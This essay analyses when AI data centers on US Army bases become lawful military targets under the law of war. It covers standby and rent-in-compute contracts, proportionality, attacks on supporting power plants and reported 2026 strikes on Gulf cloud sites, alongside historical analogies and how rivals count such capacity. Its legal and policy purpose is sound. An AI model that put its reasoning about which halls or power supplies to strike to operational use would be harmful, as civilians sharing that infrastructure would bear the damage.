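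China, Russia and North Korea are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Iran and Israel aren't parties. The protocol binds its parties only toward each other and toward opponents that accept and apply it, so a war between the United States and China would probably fall under customary law, the practice that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes the definition of a military objective as custom that binds every state. The United States accepts almost the same wording. It has joined treaties on mines and incendiary weapons that contain it, and a State Department legal adviser listed it among customary rules in 2016, though in a speech about wars against armed groups. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, quotes the speech in *Military objectives*. States disagree mainly about how broadly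 to read the definition.

### Objects that sustain a war

The United States interprets "military action" broadly. Under *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), the Army and Marine Corps handbook on land warfare, a contribution to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" counts as a contribution to military action. The classic example is raw cotton, which Union forces destroyed in the Civil War because its sale paid for almost all of the Confederacy's weapons.

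Dinstein accepts "war-fighting" but considers "war-sustaining" too broad. Under that standard, an enemy could attack the coffee or banana crop of a country that lives by exporting it, and in a long war almost any civilian activity helps sustain the fighting. The San Remo Manual, a 1995 restatement of the law of naval warfare, also rejects "war-sustaining". Defenders of the broader standard reply that the United States still applies both parts of the test and that states have often attacked economic targets.

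Even on the US view, revenue would be a poor reason to attack the example campus. If the campus generated $300 million a year in federal taxes and the country spent $1 trillion a year on defense, the taxes would cover less than three hours of military spending. An enemy would have a better case for attacking if a missile maker was designing weapons on the accelerators. Dinstein's list of military objectives includes laboratories that develop new weapons, so the campus might then be a lawful target on both views.

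### From a legal power to a target

An enemy that wanted to attack the campus because of what the government might do with it could argue as follows:

1. The government may call up the campus's computing power in a war.
2. This shows that it intends to use the campus for the military.
3. An intended military use is a "purpose" under Article 52(2).
4. The campus is therefore a military objective.

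The first step is true of almost every commercial data center in the United States, on federal land or off it, as long as the Defense Production Act is in force.

The second step is the weakest, because a government can have a power without planning to use it. In 1944 the Allies bombed the abbey of Monte Cassino in Italy, partly because they assumed any army would use such a good observation point, but the Germans had stayed out of it. Dinstein uses the case to argue that an attacker must judge purpose from an opponent's known intentions, not from a worst-case scenario. An enemy can learn from the Defense Production Act that the President has the power to order computing, but not whether he will order it from a particular data center.

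Lawyers disagree about the third step. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of strikes in the Gulf in March 2026, requires future military use to be almost certain. Dinstein requires an established intention. One government's position, which CCDCOE reproduces, refers to "foreseeable" military use of a network. The US handbook's definition is the broadest because it includes "possible" use, so an enemy relying on it could almost skip the second step. But its example is narrower, describing runways at a civilian airport that the military might need immediately because its own were out of action. The equivalent for computing would be a war in which the enemy had already destroyed the Pentagon's own data centers and the example campus was an obvious replacement.

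The fourth step leaves out half of the test, which is that attacking the campus must offer a concrete and perceptible advantage, even if the campus has a military purpose. In the low case above, secret work on the campus would take more than three months to start. If both sides expect the war to end in six weeks, destroying the campus would have little effect on secret work during the war. The enemy could answer that the advantage need not be immediate. The US handbook accepts this, and even allows attacks on bridges that an opponent might use only as alternate routes.

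Attacking a data center would bring less military advantage if the Army could move its work to another campus within a day. According to Just Security, such backups reduce the advantage but don't remove it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that the assessment of advantage must not take backups into account at all. Otherwise, a country could protect all its military data centers by building two of each.

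### Why a reserved share is better evidence

The main objection to the enemy's argument is that it would make most of the economy a target. The Pentagon could send a priority order to a bakery or a trucking firm, so if the possibility of an order gave a business a military purpose, hardly any businesses would still be civilian.

Dinstein would not give factories blanket protection, because a tractor plant can switch to making tanks, and he mentions computer hardware and software as things that can become central to a war. But he argues only against automatic exemption, and the attacker still has to show something about the particular plant.

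A standby contract can supply that evidence. Suppose the country has 20 campuses like the example, and the Army will need 50,000 accelerators from one of them. With no prior arrangement, each campus has a 5% chance of receiving the order. If one campus has a standby contract that the enemy thinks the Army is 80% likely to activate in a major war, the enemy will consider military use of that campus 16 times as likely as it would without the contract. These figures are hypothetical, but a real contract would also raise an enemy's estimate.

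The enemy's best analogy is Dinstein's hypothetical luxury liner. Its government openly plans in peacetime to turn it into a troop ship at general mobilization, so an opponent may attack it when war breaks out, even before any troops board. A published standby contract is similarly public. However, Dinstein assumes that the liner is no longer carrying passengers, while a campus on standby still serves many civilian customers. The government can also still decide not to activate the contract. The analogy is therefore stronger for a reserved hall that the cloud company has already started to empty than for the whole campus in its ordinary state.

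The wording of the contract would matter too. According to Just Security, a company's building must itself serve the military, or be all but certain to do so, to be a target. The company's contract with the military doesn't make it one. The contract would identify a particular building if the company pledged one named hall, but not if it pledged 50,000 accelerators anywhere in its 30 campuses. The Army would usually want the named hall, because it could prepare that hall for secret work before a war.

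Public statements are also evidence of intent, but their weight depends on who makes them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* calls compute "combat power" and proposes giving important data centers physical defenses comparable to those of ports and air bases. The institute is a private think tank, so its article shows little about what the government intends. The Army fact sheet that links the Dugway project to drone swarms is better evidence, because the Army will help decide what runs there.

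An attacker who remains unsure should generally not attack. Article 52(3) presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. In 2019 the US handbook reported the Pentagon's view that customary law contained no such presumption, although soldiers followed a similar rule in practice. In July 2023 *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a revision requiring commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective.

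### What the rules for ships and aircraft suggest

States have long been able to requisition merchant ships, and the law has had to decide when an enemy may sink them. Dinstein counts seven cases in the San Remo Manual. An enemy merchant ship loses its protection if it:

- takes a direct part in the fighting, for example by laying mines;
- serves as an auxiliary, for example by carrying troops;
- gathers intelligence for the armed forces;
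- refuses an order to stop or resists capture;
- carries weapons that could damage a warship;
- sails in a convoy under the protection of warships;
- otherwise contributes effectively to military action, for example by carrying military materials.

All seven depend on what the ship is doing or carrying, so none applies to a ship just because its government could requisition it. The manual has a similar list for civil aircraft. An airliner that its owner has pledged to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet therefore isn't a target while it carries tourists, but it may become one when it carries troops. By the same reasoning, a data center under a standby contract would remain civilian until the Army activated the contract.

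The comparison with freighters and airliners is less useful after activation. A freighter or an airliner usually has one job at a time, and an enemy may be able to watch it load. A data hall can run a bank's software and a targeting model at the same time, and it looks the same from outside whatever it is running.

The convoy rule may have a parallel on an Army base. Ships in a convoy lose protection because they benefit from the warships' guns. Ordinary guards at the campus gate shouldn't remove a data center's protection, any more than police at a port remove a ship's. Missile batteries around the data center would themselves be military objectives, and an enemy might take them as a sign that the Army was using the data center.

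### Five versions of the example campus

Suppose the example campus has ten halls with 50,000 accelerators each. The table applies the test to five arrangements and, for now, ignores that the campus is on a base. Under the strict reading, future use counts as a purpose only if there is an established intention. The broad reading follows the US handbook.

| Arrangement | Relevant term | Strict reading | Broad reading |
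|---|---|---|---|
| Cash rent only | Purpose | Civilian | Civilian, unless military use looks imminent |
| Rent partly in computing | Use | The hall doing military work is a military objective | Same |
| Standby contract, not activated | Purpose | Probably civilian | The pledged hall is probably a military objective in a major war |
| Standby contract, activated | Use | Halls doing military work are military objectives | Same |
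| A few military racks among civilian ones | Use | The whole hall is a military objective | Same |

If the Army receives only cash rent, it is just a landlord. An enemy arguing that the data center is a lawful target could then cite only the general powers that the government has over every company.

A campus that provides computing to the Army as rent is more exposed to lawful attack than one with an unactivated standby contract, because the Army would already be using its accelerators on the first day of the war. Whether that use makes an effective contribution to military action depends on the type of work. Planning operations or analyzing intelligence would, but storing personnel files would not if the employees had nothing to do with military capabilities. Just Security gives the example of park rangers who work for the Army Corps of Engineers.

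An unactivated standby contract is the hardest case. The strict reading seems better to me in principle, but only if activation is uncertain. If the government had announced a national mobilization that was about to begin, the two readings would differ very little.

After activation, the pledged hall becomes a military objective through use, but it can lose that status. Just Security argues that having trained a military model before its deployment isn't enough to make a data center a military objective. If the campus spent a month retraining the Army's model and then returned to commercial work, it could become civilian again, even while soldiers used the model elsewhere. An enemy could still argue that the campus remained a military objective because the contract would bring the Army back.

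According to an International Law Association study group quoted by Just Security, the prevailing view is that military use makes "the entire object" a lawful target. For a data center, the object is presumably the building, so the few military racks would make their whole hall a lawful target, while the other nine halls would remain civilian. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on "the specific facility, at the specific moment". A cloud company can move some jobs from one hall to another in minutes, so an enemy's information about which hall the Army was using could quickly go out of date.

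### The base and its power plant

A data center's location on an Army base could matter more than any of these arrangements. Under the US handbook, military bases are targets in themselves, and an attacker needn't apply the two-part test to them. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 4* also lists bases as military by nature. Dinstein writes that a supermarket inside a large base "cannot be immune from attack". By that logic, even a campus that paid only cash rent would be at risk.

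But a supermarket among barracks is a weak precedent for a private data center at the edge of a desert range. Carlyle's parcel is roughly an eighth of one percent of Fort Bliss, which covers about 1.1 million acres, and a bomb on the parcel might not damage anything the Army uses. States also disagree about how to treat civilian buildings inside a large target such as a base. The more convincing reading is that the campus's location exposes it to damage from attacks on the base but does not entitle an enemy to aim at a distant commercial data hall. The Air Force's plan to move the fence would support that reading, but an enemy could still cite the US handbook against it.

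The power plant is more clearly a target if it supplies the base. Dinstein lists power plants that serve the military among objects that are military by nature, and he also considers an integrated civilian and military grid a military objective. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition attacked Iraq's grid, which weakened its air defenses but also stopped the pumps that supplied civilians with water. On the example campus, a successful attack on the plant would shut down all 500,000 accelerators without hitting any of the halls. The Army's demand for emergency electricity may therefore give an enemy a better legal argument for an attack than a standby contract would.

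A nuclear plant would have some extra protection. Article 56 of the protocol forbids attacking a nuclear power station if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, unless the plant gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Article 56 binds only the protocol's parties, and Dinstein regards it as new law that hadn't become custom.

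### Harm to civilians who share the building

An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. An attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

Suppose the military racks hold 500 of the 50,000 accelerators in one hall. A missile would probably destroy the rest as well, and at $30,000 each, the civilian loss would be

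49,500 × $30,000 ≈ $1.49 billion

According to Just Security, the United States and Israel wouldn't count this loss, because they treat an entire indivisible building as a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many others would count damage to servers that the attacker could identify as purely civilian. The second view protects customers much more. It also fits data centers better, because the racks may belong to different companies and an attacker with network access might be able to disable only the military ones.

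Under both views, harm to people in or near the hall and to neighboring civilian buildings counts. So does indirect physical harm that the attacker could foresee, such as patients dying because a hospital lost its records. Inconvenience, such as a day without food-delivery apps, doesn't count. Lawyers haven't settled whether a civilian system's loss of function counts when nobody suffers physical harm, or whether data is an "object" that an attack can damage.

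These rules may protect a data center less than its importance to civilians suggests, because an attacker has to weigh only foreseeable harm. Cloud companies rarely publish which customers use which building. A hospital that keeps the location of its records secret for security reasons may also make it harder for an enemy to foresee the harm from an attack.

The expected military advantage varies just as much as the expected civilian harm. Stopping 500 accelerators used to plan supply deliveries would justify far less civilian harm than stopping 50,000 used to select targets. If a cyber operation could cut off the military racks at similar cost and with a similar chance of success, the attacker should generally prefer it to a missile.

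The engineers are civilians, and their deaths would count too. UNIDIR raises the possibility that some technicians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Replacing a cooling pump seems too remote from the fighting to qualify, but adjusting a targeting model during an operation would be closer to direct participation.

### The defender's duty to keep them apart

Article 58 requires the defending country, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. The article doesn't bind the United States as a treaty rule, but customary law contains a similar duty to take feasible precautions. The US handbook tells commanders to take reasonable steps to separate their units from civilians.

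Leasing base land for commercial data centers partly works against this duty. The 1,400 acres held no civilian computers before the lease, but afterward they might hold 450,000 accelerators serving banks, shops and hospitals, beside a base that an enemy may attack at any time. The Army could reply that an empty desert range is safer for civilians than the suburbs where data centers often stand. That argument is good for Dugway but weaker for Fort Bliss, which adjoins El Paso, a city of almost 700,000 people.

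Just Security describes three ways a military can reduce the risk. It can avoid commercial data centers, as South Korea did when it built a central data center for its defense secrets. It can keep its work in physically separate buildings or portable modules. If neither is practical, it can at least avoid sharing a building with critical services such as health care and banking.

The rules for Secret work already require dedicated equipment, but keeping that equipment in a locked room inside a commercial hall wouldn't protect neighboring customers from a missile. The Army could ask for a separate building, some distance from the others, with its own cooling and power supply. An enemy could more easily identify and lawfully attack that building, but the other halls would be safer.

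Separating military work from civilian services would be expensive during a war, so the lease and standby contract should settle how to do it before construction. They could bar hospitals and emergency services from the pledged hall, or require the cloud company to keep a working copy of those services elsewhere. If the Army still put military work beside a hospital's records, an enemy would have to consider the harm to patients, because one side's failure to take precautions doesn't release the other from its own duties.

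## How rivals count civilian assets that a state can call up

A rival's military planners may count the example campus as US military capacity even if the rival's lawyers consider it civilian. The lawyers judge whether attacking a particular building at a particular moment would be lawful, while the planners estimate how much of a civilian asset US forces could use in a war, how soon, and how certain the call-up is. In law, doubt about a civilian building's status usually protects it. Planners have a reason to count a doubtful asset, because leaving out something that later appears in the war is usually a worse mistake than including something that doesn't.

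For more than a century, countries have estimated how many merchant ships their rivals could call up. In 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centers that it associated with the US military.

### The Lusitania and the Mauretania

In 1903 the fastest liners on the Atlantic were German, and an American group led by the banker J. P. Morgan had bought several British shipping lines. The British government responded with an agreement that kept the Cunard line British and gave the navy a claim on its ships.

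The terms resembled a standby contract with a cheap loan attached. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1903), the government would lend Cunard £2.6 million at 2.75% to build two very fast liners, and pay it £150,000 a year. In return the government could hire or buy any ship in the fleet. The plans for the two liners needed the approval of the Admiralty, which ran the navy, according to a summary in Maritime History of the Great Lakes. The agreement also fixed hire prices in advance, at up to 25 shillings (£1.25) per ton per month. Titanic Inquiry Project's *Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry*, the official report on the loss of the Lusitania, gives its size as 30,395 tons, so at the top rate it would have cost

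30,395 × £1.25 ≈ £38,000 a month

The member of Parliament for Dundee complained that Cunard would owe about £165,000 a year on the loan and receive £150,000 a year in subsidy, so it would get two enormous ships for a net £15,000 a year. Supporters replied that no company would build such fast ships for profit. One cited a committee's estimate that running a liner at 24 to 25 knots would lose about £125,000 a year. On that view, the subsidy paid for speed the navy wanted, because passenger fares wouldn't cover it.

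The government published the agreement, and in 1913 a Treasury minister told Parliament that the £150,000 paid for rights to hire or buy the two ships "as armed cruisers", according to Hansard (1913). Both ships were on the official list of armed merchant cruisers and in the 1914 edition of Jane's, a naval handbook, according to rmslusitania.info's *War*. The Jane's entry is weaker evidence than it looks, because the handbook included liners from every country if they could exceed 18 knots, whoever had paid for them.

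Britain counted foreign liners in much the same way. The Spectator reported that in 1913 Winston Churchill, who headed the Admiralty, said it was equipping British liners because other great powers had reserved the right to convert theirs into cruisers.

When war broke out in August 1914, the Admiralty immediately told Cunard that it intended to requisition both liners, according to Seligmann's *Was it a warship or a passenger ship?* The Admiralty then changed its mind. Each ship burned 910 tons of coal a day at high speed, and the navy was short of guns. From November, the Lusitania carried passengers across the Atlantic about once a month, with six of its 25 boilers shut down to save coal and labor, according to the Titanic Inquiry Project.

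By the end of 1914, a German planner should have stopped counting the Lusitania among the liners the British navy would use as cruisers. A count based only on Britain's legal rights would still have included it, because those rights had not changed. But the Mauretania later served as a troopship, so a liner that was too expensive to use as a cruiser could still be useful for another military job.

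On May 7, 1915, a German submarine sank the Lusitania off Ireland, killing nearly 1,200 people. Three weeks later Germany sent the United States a note, reproduced in rmslusitania.info's *German Response to the Sinking of the Lusitania* (1915). Germany described the ship as one of the liners "constructed with Government funds as auxiliary cruisers", pointed out that it was on the British navy list, and alleged that it had carried hidden guns, Canadian troops and 5,400 cases of ammunition. The United States replied that Germany was "misinformed" about the guns and troops, according to a draft in the U.S. Department of State's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*. The ship had carried rifle ammunition and shells, but the Admiralty had never armed it.

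The subsidy and the navy list probably did little to cause the attack. The submarine's commander later claimed he hadn't recognized the ship before firing, and Germany had announced in February that it would sink Allied ships around Britain without warning. The 1903 agreement gave Germany a way to justify the attack afterward, even though the navy had given up its plan to use the ship as a cruiser.

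### China's civilian ferries

China's navy has long had too few landing ships to carry a full invasion force to Taiwan, so US analysts watch the country's roll-on/roll-off ferries, which vehicles can drive on and off. A 2010 law lets the Chinese state requisition civilian property in a mobilization but requires it to pay compensation. That power is too broad to reveal much about any particular ship, but the building standards are more specific. Since 2015, shipyards have had to build five types of civilian vessel, including container ships and roll-on/roll-off ferries, to "national defense requirements", according to Overt Defense's *Pentagon Releases New Report on China’s Military* (2023).

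Published counts of China's civilian ships measure different things. In a leaked report, the US Defense Intelligence Agency counted about 30 modified ferries in military drills in 2022 and about 70 ferries under construction, according to SOFX's *US Intelligence Warns China’s Commercial Ferries Could Bolster Taiwan Invasion Plans* (2025). Reuters used ship tracking and satellite images to identify 12 civilian vessels, six of them car ferries, in landing exercises in the summer of 2025, according to Baird Maritime's *China’s "shadow navy" rehearses for Taiwan invasion*. Adding the agency's two figures to get 100 military ferries would count ships still under construction alongside those that had trained with the army.

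Some of the ferries' features are hard to explain commercially, such as the strengthened bow doors and shallow-water ballast systems listed in Army Recognition's *U.S. Intel*. As with the liners' speed, a planner can reasonably ask who wanted these features if ordinary customers didn't need them.

The exercises probably raised US estimates more than the legal power did. An ordinary ferry needs a port to unload, and an invader might not capture one intact. Kennedy, in *RO-RO Ferries and the Expansion of the PLA's Landing Ship Fleet*, argues that China's military also wants ferries to launch amphibious vehicles toward beaches from offshore. In July and August 2025, the military used civilian cargo ships with a landing-craft design to put vehicles directly on shore. Analysts already knew of this type of ship, but the China Maritime Studies Institute's *Flooding the Zone* (2026) reports that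 it had only carried vehicles from port to port in earlier exercises.

The main dispute is about how much the fleet could deliver. Dahm (2024) reviewed the 2023 exercises in *Beyond Chinese Ferry Tales* and found significant progress, but concluded that the civilian fleet probably couldn't support a major invasion of Taiwan and probably wouldn't be able to until at least 2030. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon still thought China might have too little amphibious transport, according to 19FortyFive's *New Pentagon Report*.

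The 2025 landings weaken Dahm's forecast only slightly, because putting vehicles on an undefended beach in summer is far easier than supplying an army under fire. Yuster Yu, a retired Taiwanese naval officer, told Reuters in a report reposted by Station HYPO that these preparations were more worrying than China's aircraft carriers. Both could be right, since Yu was judging China's intentions from the exercises and Dahm was judging its capacity.

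### The attacks on data centers in the Gulf

On February 28, 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states. Amazon confirmed that the attacks "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Most accounts date all three strikes to March 1, but some date part of the damage to March 2.

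The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power. One site also flooded, PYMNTS reported. The strikes knocked out two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. An availability zone is a group of data centers meant to keep working if another group fails. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food-delivery services went down. Almost two months later, on April 30, Amazon still said the region could not reliably support customers, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

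Iran's later claims are less certain. Its Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 American technology companies on March 31 and claimed on April 2 to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July it claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site, but w.media found no confirmation on Amazon's public status page. Microsoft denied an earlier Iranian claim about one of its data centers.

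Iran gave two different reasons for its data center attacks. In March, Iranian state media reported that the Guard had chosen an Amazon site because the company supported US military activities, a claim that reporters couldn't verify. In July, the Guard described its attack as retaliation for US strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, a reason unrelated to how the data center was being used.

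According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military uses Amazon's cloud, including for an unclassified version of Claude, but it didn't disclose whether the March attacks affected its work. Iran's reported reason for the strikes was Amazon's role as a supplier, and it identified no military work in the buildings hit. None of the three damaged sites was on a US base. Iran apparently didn't require a site to be on US government land or under a wartime contract before treating it as part of the American war effort, although retaliation may have mattered more than any estimate of capacity.

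### The evidence behind the estimates

The table sets out the evidence that rivals had, or cited, in each case.

| Evidence | British liners | Chinese ferries | Gulf data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal claim | Rights to hire or buy, in a published agreement | A general mobilization law | None cited |
| State money | Cheap loan and yearly subsidy | Less prominent than the building standards | None cited |
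| Technical fitness | Speed | Bow doors and ballast systems | Not mentioned |
| Exercises | Not cited by Germany | Drills since at least 2019 | None cited |
| Actual use | Ammunition as cargo, but no service as cruisers | Drills only | The US military was an Amazon customer |

A general power to requisition didn't distinguish one asset from another in any of these cases. It made the ferries available in principle, but analysts watched particular ones because of their doors and what they did in exercises.

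State money is good evidence when it buys something that customers wouldn't. A planner would learn little if the Army leased the example campus for cash at a fair market rent, but a lot if the Army paid the cloud company to build a windowless hall with alarms, guards and a link to the military's secret network. A bank renting accelerators has no use for that link.

Exercises are also harder to observe at a data center. Satellite images can show a ferry unloading a tank, but if the cloud company spent a day switching 1,000 accelerators from commercial to military work, the campus would look the same from above. A rival would have to rely on spies, leaks or what the Army published, and would probably assume a larger capacity than it could prove.

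### Foreign views of data centers on US bases

The 李 article on trading land for computing power shows what a Chinese planner can easily read about these projects. It says the Army ultimately wants a campus that combines commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and on-site energy. It also quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll calling the Fort Bliss project the Pentagon's first hyperscale data center. A private company would own the center and sell most of its capacity, but a planner who took Driscoll's description literally would count the whole campus as the Pentagon's.

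The article is financial journalism. It draws on the Financial Times, ends with a warning to investors, and treats energy, water, supply chains and local opposition as the main risks. It reports no view from China's government or military, so it doesn't show how either of them counts the campuses. Iran's threats to American technology companies aren't evidence of a Chinese or Russian position either. Those threats were official, but they concerned companies in the Gulf during a war, not data centers on bases in Texas or Utah.

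American writing about China gives a rough idea of how Chinese analysts might count American assets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute article on vulnerable data centers states that China plans more than 300 new data centers combining commercial and defense functions and treats computing as defense infrastructure. It describes the whole national program this way without examining who owns the land or what the contracts allow. The article also argues that the boundary between civilian computing and military command has effectively vanished in the United States. If Chinese analysts reason similarly, they already count large commercial campuses in Virginia, and a lease at Fort Bliss would change little.

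A military staff with limited time and missiles would need a finer distinction than "all computing is military", though.

### Whether the site and the contract change the count

Rivals would probably count this computing power wherever it was located. The Defense Production Act applies to a cloud company in a business park as much as to one on a base. Accelerators also need no modification comparable to strengthening a ship's bow door, because the machines that train a commercial model can train a military one. And Iran attacked the Gulf data centers even though there was no reported evidence that any government had special rights over them.

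The opposing argument is that a legal power doesn't establish how soon the military could use a particular campus, or how likely it is to do so. To a planner preparing for a six-week war, it matters a great deal whether a data hall could take military work on the third day or its owner would still be reviewing an order in the third week.

A calculation using the 20 campuses from the earlier example suggests when each argument is right. The Army again needs 50,000 accelerators from one of them. With no standby contract, all 20 are equally likely to supply them. If one campus has a contract, it has an 80% chance of being the supplier, and the other 19 split the remaining 20% equally. A campus with a contract supplies all 50,000 within a week, while one under a priority order takes until the third month. For unclassified work, the rival multiplies the number of accelerators a campus would supply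 by the likelihood that it is the supplier.

| What the rival is counting | No standby contract | Standby contract at one campus |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 campuses, end of first week | 0 | 40,000 |
| All 20 campuses, end of third month | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The campus with the contract, third month | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| Each of the others, third month | 2,500 | About 530 |

For a long war, the contract doesn't change the national total, so a rival deciding how much computing power it must match could rightly ignore it. For a short war, the contract raises the total from zero to 40,000. In any war, it also changes the estimates for individual campuses, so a rival choosing which sites to watch, hack or attack would concentrate on the one with the contract and give the other 19 about a fifth of their previous weight. The probabilities are invented, and ordinary purchases would provide some computing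 in the first week, but different numbers would give the same pattern.

A campus's location should affect a rival's count less than the operator's contracts do. A rival could reasonably give a campus on an Army base somewhat more weight because the base is more secure. Otherwise, a campus whose operator pays cash rent and has no military customers should count about the same on or off the base. Rivals may still overrate the one on the base, because its location is easier to learn than the terms of the cloud company's contracts.

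The Gulf attacks suggest that a rival may count a whole company instead of a single campus, because the reason Iran published in March was about Amazon. If a cloud company pledged 50,000 accelerators on an Army base in Utah, an enemy might treat its data centers in Bahrain or Poland as part of the same effort, even though the contract gave the Army no right to use them. A company with 30 campuses around the world would want to consider that risk before signing.

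### Disclosures that a rival could believe

A government can easily convince a rival that a civilian asset has a military role, because the rival has little reason to doubt an admission. Convincing the rival that the role is small is much harder. In a 1915 note defending its sinking of the Lusitania, Germany repeated what Britain had published about the ship's funding and its place on the navy list. Germany also claimed that the ship carried guns. It didn't, but Germany couldn't see that for itself. The sinking had outraged the world and Germany was defending it, so the note isn't a reliable guide to what German planners privately believed. Still, the British disclosures had not prevented the accusation.

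Publishing the Army's leases would also do more to convince a rival that the Army could claim the compute in wartime than that it couldn't. If a lease required the developer to rent only to a cloud company with a standby contract, a rival would believe it. If the lease didn't mention war, the rival would learn only that the lease gave the Army no special right. The Army could still have a separate contract with the cloud company or send it a priority order. Even a promise never to use the campus for military work would be weak evidence, since the Army and the developer could quickly amend the lease.

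Rivals would find a stated military share even harder to believe. If the Army announced that it used 2% of the example campus, its share would be 10,000 accelerators drawing 20 megawatts. A rival might estimate the campus's total power use from the heat of its cooling system, but a 10% error would put the estimate off by up to 100 megawatts, five times the announced military load. The rival also couldn't tell from the heat which customer was using which machine. A share that the Army receives as rent is only a minimum, because the Army can buy more.

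Statements to investors may be more credible. The developer would risk lawsuits if it told its bondholders that the government could call up at most 30% of the campus when the true figure was 60%. Lenders would also have studied the contract before setting an interest rate. But the figure would cover only what the government could call up under the contract, not through priority orders. A suspicious rival would also know that US law lets the government exempt companies from some financial record-keeping rules on national security grounds.

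Physically separating secret work would convince a rival more than documents would. The Army could put all of that work in one separate building and let outside inspectors confirm that the commercial halls had no secure rooms. The inspectors wouldn't have to enter the military building or see any customer's data. They couldn't rule out unclassified military jobs in the commercial halls, since such jobs can start and stop within minutes. But they could show that those halls were months away from handling secret work, which would be enough for a planner expecting a short war to leave them out of the count.

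The Army could also announce when a claim ends. After the Admiralty decided against using the Lusitania as a cruiser, the ship's place on the navy list was no longer of much use to Britain, but Germany could still cite it. Announcing that a standby contract had expired would give rivals some evidence that the claim had ended. The evidence would be stronger if the cloud company had also removed the secure room and its link to the secret network, because rebuilding them would take months.

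Any of these disclosures would help an enemy find the pledged hall. But if the location stays secret, a rival that knows the Army has a contract would have to suspect all 20 campuses. In the example, publishing the location would cut the rival's estimate for each of the other 19 campuses from 2,500 accelerators to about 530, which would benefit the banks and hospitals that use those campuses.
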